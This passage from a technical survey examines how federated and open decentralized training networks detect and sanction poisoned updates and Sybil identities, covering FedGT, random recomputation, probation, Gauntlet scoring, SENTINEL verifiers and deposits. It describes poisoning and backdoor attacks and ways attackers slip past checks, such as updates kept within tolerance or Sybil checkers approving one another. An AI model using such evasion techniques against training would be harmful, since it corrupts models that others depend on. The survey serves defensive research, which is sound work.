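A client can also spoil the sum by using the wrong mask. Suppose clients 1 and 2 have agreed on a mask of 5. Client 1 adds 5, but client 2 subtracts 50, so the sum is 45 too low. Lu and colleagues say that ACORN can detect this kind of error but not identify who caused it. In WhiteCloak, each client commits to its masks, and the server compares the commitments. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two clients cheated. Both must then reveal the mask, and other clients use their shares of the secret keys to reconstruct the correct one, which is 5 and shows that client 2 cheated.

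These methods cannot identify a client whose update follows the rules but harms the model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Armadillo, and VeilFL excludes harmful updates of normal length from its goals.

To find the clients that send poisoned updates, the server needs more than the sum of all updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts group testing, a method that finds infected people by testing mixed samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups, sees the sum of each group's updates and tests whether it looks poisoned. It then works out which set of malicious clients would best explain the test results.

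In one example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only client 1 is malicious and the tests are accurate, the first group fails and the second passes. This clears clients 2, 3 and 5 but leaves clients 1 and 4 under suspicion. If client 2 is malicious, both groups fail, and the method flags all five clients. Larger designs use more groups to tell clients apart, but enough Sybils can still contaminate every group.

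Overlapping groups also reduce privacy. If one group contains clients 1 to 3 and another contains clients 1 to 4, the server can subtract the first sum from the second to get client 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose groups that prevent the server from isolating any client's update this way. In tests with 15 clients, some of which had swapped labels, the method identified and removed the malicious clients with few errors. It is intended for federations of up to about 50 institutions.

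### What a flag is worth

A failed proof is strong evidence that a client broke a rule, but a flag from a statistical detector is much weaker evidence, especially when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million clients are malicious, and a detector flags 95% of them and 1% of the honest clients. It flags 950 malicious clients and 9,990 honest ones, so only 8.7% of the flagged clients are malicious.

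The same detector's flags would be much more convincing in a federation of ten hospitals with one attacker. On average, it would flag 0.95 malicious hospitals and 0.09 honest ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. However, a 1% false-positive rate may be unrealistic for hospitals, whose honest updates often look unusual because patients differ from one hospital to another.

Requiring several flags helps only if the errors are random. The table compares two cases for the million clients. In one, every honest client has a 1% chance of being flagged in each round. In the other, half of the false flags fall on the same clients every round, for example because those clients have rare data.

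| Flags required | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients caught, random errors | Share malicious | Honest clients caught, recurring errors | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 903 | 100 | 90% | 5,020 | 15% |
| 3 | 857 | 1 | 99.9% | 4,995 | 15% |

Three flags are almost conclusive if a detector's errors are random, but if the errors recur for the same clients, about 85% of clients with three flags are still honest. A system that counts faults would therefore punish honest clients with unusual data if it treated a detector's flags as faults. VeilFL and WhiteCloak avoid this by counting only broken rules as faults.

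Counting flags also requires clients to return. In the phone service described earlier, only about one phone in 800 would take part more than once, so almost none could collect three flags.

### Matching the sanction to the evidence

If only 8.7% of the clients a detector flags are malicious, the server could reasonably ignore a flagged update for one round. It would lose about 1% of honest contributions, which matters little unless they contain data that no other client has. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify, because it would exclude 9,990 honest clients to stop 950 malicious ones. Enforcing it anonymously would also take a lot of computation. With 10,940 banned clients, the list would be over 400 times as long as in WhiteCloak's tests. If processing time grew in proportion, each client's work would increase from 0.8 seconds to more than five minutes.

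Revealing names on this evidence would be even worse, since more than nine in ten of the people named would be innocent. Even when a flag is correct, the person named may not be the attacker. The credential may belong to someone whose phone was hijacked, or to someone who rented out their identity but did not design the attack.

Breaking a rule justifies a stronger sanction, but participants can break rules by mistake. Mishra and colleagues note that an honest client may exceed the length limit by accident, which is one reason they do not reveal a name after a single fault. In a federation of named hospitals, Tertulino and colleagues let the issuer revoke all of a hospital's existing credentials. The hospital can return only with a new one, so the consortium has a chance to hear the hospital's explanation before readmitting it.

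Anonymous clients also need a way to appeal bans. In WhiteCloak, a banned client can resubmit its original proof together with a hash recorded at the time. The server checks the proof again and, if the proof is valid, lifts the ban. A dishonest server could refuse, so Lu and colleagues also sketch a shared record that would let clients check the server's decisions.

This kind of appeal works only when a proof can show whether the client followed the rule. A client flagged by a detector for an unusual update cannot prove in the same way that its data are genuine. A hospital could let an independent auditor inspect its records, but few phone users would hand over everything they had typed so that they could help train a keyboard model again. The client also has to know that it was rejected. Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol hides rejections from everyone except the server, so an honest hospital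 would not know it had anything to appeal.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. A model that helps diagnose patients could be a high-risk system, while one that suggests the next word on a keyboard probably would not be. The article does not mention federated learning or require providers to identify whoever sent a poisoned update, so a provider could try to comply by using robust aggregation with anonymous clients.

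As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028.

Data protection law also affects how an operator can punish clients. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a pseudonym counts as personal data for anyone who can reasonably connect it to a person. A handle in VeilFL's fault log could therefore be personal data for the issuer, which keeps the directory of names. The regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, and generally entitles those people to human review. Automatically reporting a phone's owner as an attacker might have such an effect, though ignoring one update from the phone is very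 unlikely to.

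## Open training networks whose data can be checked

In ordinary federated learning, the server cannot repeat a client's training because it does not have the client's data. But in some networks, strangers lend their computers to train one model over the internet on text or images that anyone can download. A checker with the same data, starting model and training program can repeat a client's calculation and compare the results. A client that made up its update or swapped the labels would fail this test even if its update looked normal.

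The network can therefore check a client's work without knowing who the client is. This does not help with hospital records or private messages, which a checker is not allowed to see. Repeating every calculation would also double the computation needed for training, so networks check a sample or use a test that needs less computation.

### How often a bad update escapes

Suppose a checker recomputes each update with probability $p$, independently of the others. A client that sends $k$ bad updates then escapes detection with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.1$ and $k=10$, this is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

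If Sybils can serve as checkers, they can approve one another's bad updates. If a share $s$ of the checkers are Sybils, the probability of escape rises to $(1-p(1-s))^k$. The table uses $p=0.1$.

| Bad updates | No Sybil checkers | 40% Sybil checkers | 80% Sybil checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 36% |

The formula holds only if clients cannot predict which updates the checkers will pick. In *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying a scientist's training run, the scientist commits to the work first. A number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which parts the verifier repeats.

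A ban achieves little if the client can return for free. With $p=0.1$ and honest checkers, a check catches a client after ten bad updates on average. If a new identity costs $25, each bad update costs an average of $2.50. If an identity requires 1,000 rounds of honest work, each bad update takes an average of 100 rounds of that work.

### Clients that check one another

An early protocol combined random checks with bans and a limit on each update's influence. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed it for networks with no central server and no trusted clients. They assumed that every client has access to all the training data and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Each step works as follows:

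1. Each client computes an update from a batch of data chosen by a public random seed. It publishes a hash of the update so that it cannot change it later.
2. The clients divide the updates into slices. Each client combines everyone's versions of one slice, using centred clipping to limit outliers.
3. The clients jointly generate a random number, which determines who checks whom.
4. Each checker repeats another client's calculation instead of computing its own next update. If the results differ, it accuses that client.
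5. Everyone repeats the disputed calculation. They ban the accused client if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

A client could also cheat when it combines its slice. The others can detect this because centred clipping chooses the result $x$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i (g_i-x)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i-x\rVert}\right)=0,$$

where $g_i$ is client $i$'s version of the slice and $\tau$ is the clipping limit. Take the earlier example of five honest updates from 0.8 to 1.2 and two Sybils that send −5. If $\tau=1$, the result is 0.6. The honest clients' differences from it add up to 2, and the Sybils' differences, each limited to −1, add up to −2.

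Each client publishes its own term, and everyone checks that the terms add up to zero. For long vectors, clients choose a random direction after the result is fixed, and each publishes only its term's component along that direction. The random checks also cover these published numbers.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 clients, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The network usually banned them all within 150 steps, which is consistent with the escape formula. With one checker per step, each attacker had about a 1/16 chance of being checked, and the checker had a 9/16 chance of being honest. Each attacker therefore had about a 3.5% chance of being detected per step and about a 0.5% chance of surviving 150 steps.

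With strong clipping and one checker, the model recovered from every attack except one that kept malicious updates within the normal range. To recover from that attack, it needed two checkers, which used an eighth of the network's computing power. Without an attack, strong clipping reduced final accuracy by 0.6%. The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model that is small by current standards, with seven of 16 machines malicious. The model recovered in much less time than retraining from the start would have taken.

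Outsiders cannot verify that a client has refused to send data, so the protocol has another rule for refusals, which lets any client remove another by leaving too. Seven attackers among 16 clients gain nothing from this rule, because each use removes one attacker and at most one honest client. If an attacker removes an honest client, six attackers remain among 14 clients, a slightly smaller share. But if attackers could rejoin for free, they could use the rule to remove every honest client.

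### Making newcomers work for admission

Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period to make rejoining harder. A newcomer computes updates and publishes their hashes, but the network leaves these updates out of the average. The newcomer also cannot combine slices or check others. It becomes a full member once randomly chosen checkers have approved $T$ of its updates. The network bans a participant for a single missing or incorrect result, even after probation.

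This makes it wasteful to split one machine between several Sybils. If a machine works for one identity with probability $q$ in each step and for a second identity the rest of the time, the expected number that pass probation is

$$q^T+(1-q)^T.$$

With $T=10$ and an equal split, this is about 0.002. If the machine works for only one identity, that identity is certain to pass. The number of identities an adversary can maintain should therefore be roughly proportional to its computing power. A machine can solve Douceur's puzzles for one identity after another, but this test requires every identity to keep working for as long as it stays in the network.

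Honest newcomers must also do this probation work, which does not improve the model. In a network of 100 clients with ten checkers per step, a newcomer is checked about once every ten steps, so $T=20$ would take about 200 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a probation long enough for the model to recover from an attack before a banned attacker can return. In their tests, 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery.

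Sybils that have become checkers can approve one another without repeating the calculations, then use the saved time to support more identities. The attackers' share of computing power must therefore stay somewhat below half. A banned attacker can also return after another probation. The researchers proved that training converges with a fixed set of attackers, but they have no proof for Sybils and call this part of the protocol a heuristic.

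### Making checks practical

Comparing hashes works only if honest computers get exactly the same result, and different graphics processors (GPUs) often do not. They may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

One solution is to allow small differences between the original and repeated results. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the tolerance by measuring how much honest results differ across ten GPUs. Their system is for companies that pay a provider to train a model. The provider commits to its work, and a committee with an honest majority then repeats randomly chosen parts. If the results differ by more than the tolerance, the provider loses a deposit.

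The system wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest work, and all the tested attacks failed, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. It added 14.3% computing overhead. The system checks only one provider, so the tests don't cover Sybils, but an open network could use the same kind of tolerance.

Some work is much faster to check than to do. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a network in which untrusted machines generate text for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A verifier can check all of the text in as little as 1% of the time the machines take to generate it.

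### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Gauntlet measures whether each update improves the model instead of repeating the client's calculation, so clients can use more data or better methods than the network prescribes. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Templar AI used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join without approval and earn tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network. Participants can be anonymous, according to the network's founding document, as quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025).

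A computer called a validator tests each update on a random sample of text $D$. If $L$ is the model's error, $w$ its current parameters and $g_i$ client $i$'s update, written here as a change to be added to the model, the score is

$$L(w,D)-L(w+\beta g_i,D),$$

where $\beta$ scales the update down to make the test more reliable. Scores vary greatly from round to round, so the validator ranks a few clients against one another and gradually adjusts their long-term ratings. It tested five clients per round in the live run.

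Clients can see one another's updates, so a client could copy someone else's work or submit the same update under two identities. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each client its own text in every round. The validator compares the update's effect on that text, $D_i$, with its effect on random text, $D$. It then adjusts a running score:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \gamma\mu_i + (1-\gamma)\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\text{score on } D_i-\text{score on } D\bigr).$$

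A client that trains on its assigned text should usually improve the model more on that text than on other text, so its $\mu_i$ becomes positive, while a copier's should stay near zero. Gauntlet multiplies $\mu_i$ by the client's rating, which leaves copiers with little or no credit. The test may still miss an adversary that trains one update on the text assigned to two Sybils and submits it under both names.

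Gauntlet also squares the resulting scores to calculate rewards. If scores are proportional to computing power, one client with ten GPUs earns 100 units, while ten clients with one GPU each earn 10 in total. Squaring discourages participants from splitting their GPUs among several clients only if scores rise faster than the square root of computing power. If they rise with the square root, both arrangements earn 10.

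In the live run, the 15 clients with the highest scores had equal weight in the average and the others had none, so rewards did not determine a client's influence on the model. Someone who wanted to control the model would therefore gain from holding eight of those 15 places, even if running one powerful client would earn more.

The network scaled all updates to the same length, as FLTrust does. An update that plants a backdoor may still pass, because it can also improve the model on ordinary text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can do damage before the client's score falls.

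Their controlled tests covered a client with twice the usual data and another that was three rounds behind, but no deliberate poisoning. They report that equal scaling greatly reduced the impact of malicious or faulty clients in practice. After 20,000 rounds, the model performed about as well as a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. Open training worked in this run, but the results don't show how much poisoning it could withstand.

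### A much larger run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run that used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The updated system gave a negative score to clients whose updates improved the model more on random text than on their assigned text.

An average of 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round. The network could use up to 20 of these updates and used 16.9 on average. The unused updates may have been copied, faulty or surplus, so one cannot tell from these figures how many attacks Gauntlet stopped.

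At least 70 identities contributed during the run. The operators call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one participant could also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants.

Honest participation was expensive because each client was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs. If every Sybil needed its own hardware, an adversary would need at least 88 GPUs to fill 11 of the 20 places. The attack would be cheaper if Sybils could share work without being detected.

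The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that the model would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026. The network had been through a governance crisis by April and was planning a much larger run, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the vendor BlockEden.xyz.

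### Splitting one model among strangers

In the Gauntlet runs, each client trains a full copy of the model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a network in which each client holds only one group of layers, called a stage, and the results pass from stage to stage. Their company, Pluralis Research, used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. In total, 330 machines contributed, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times.

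Anyone could apply to contribute, but a Pluralis program called the Authorizer checked each machine's software before admitting it, and only Pluralis's machines averaged the clients' parameters. Newcomers whose copy of a stage was out of date had no weight in that average for 500 steps. This waiting period resembles Gorbunov and colleagues' probation, but it was meant to let newcomers catch up and did not require them to pass checks of their work.

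The average also gave more weight to machines that had processed more samples. A machine that got modified software past the Authorizer could overstate its count to gain influence, just as a client in federated averaging can by lying about its data size. Avraham and colleagues measured the network's speed and how well it coped with failures and departures, which are easier to handle than deliberate attacks.

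In *SENTINEL*, a separate study from the same company, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and placed trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it and flags clients whose signals differ too much from that average. The researchers rejected random checks because some attacks can damage the model within a few steps.

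The table shows results for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained by 128 clients, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82 (lower is better).

| Attack | Attackers found | Loss without verifiers | Loss with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending only zeros to the next stage | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Sending the next stage results from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
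| Replacing gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Reversing the sign of 1% of gradient values | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

The verifiers caught the attacks that would have ruined training but missed some that did less damage. In a test with several kinds of attack at once and 37.5% of clients malicious, they found 92% of the attackers, but 16% of the clients they flagged were honest. These attacks were meant to disrupt training, so the results do not show whether the verifiers would catch a backdoor.

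The method also requires an honest majority in every stage and an initial period with only honest clients. With eight clients per stage, four Sybils in one stage are enough to remove its honest majority. Assigning clients to stages at random makes this less likely, but Agora instead sends newcomers to stages that need more machines. An adversary might therefore gain control of a stage by joining when it is short of machines.

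### Deposits and rewards

A network can also make identities costly by requiring deposits. In *MAGNET* (2026), a client that cheats loses part of its deposit and its future rewards. Honest work is more profitable than cheating if

$$sB+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^tR>G,$$

where $B$ is the deposit, $s$ the share lost, $R$ the reward per round, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $G$ the gain from cheating. For example, a client might lose half of a $1,000 deposit and future rewards of $10 per round. With $\gamma=0.99$, these rewards are worth $990, so the total penalty is $1,490. If the network catches only 65% of cheats, as in the earlier example with ten bad updates, the expected penalty falls to about $970.

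Each Sybil needs its own deposit, so 100 Sybils would tie up $100,000. But the attacker loses money only on the Sybils the network catches. *MAGNET*'s analysis also assumes that clients want to make a profit, so it does not cover an attacker willing to lose money to damage the model.

Rewards can attract Sybils. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) considers a privacy-preserving system that pays the same amount to every client whose update passes a quality threshold. If $K$ Sybils barely pass alongside $n$ honest clients, the Sybils receive $K/(n+K)$ of the rewards. Ten Sybils among ten honest clients would receive half. If their updates were half as good and rewards were proportional to quality, they would receive a third, and squaring the scores would reduce this to a fifth. Hiding exact scores to protect clients' privacy therefore makes Sybils more profitable.
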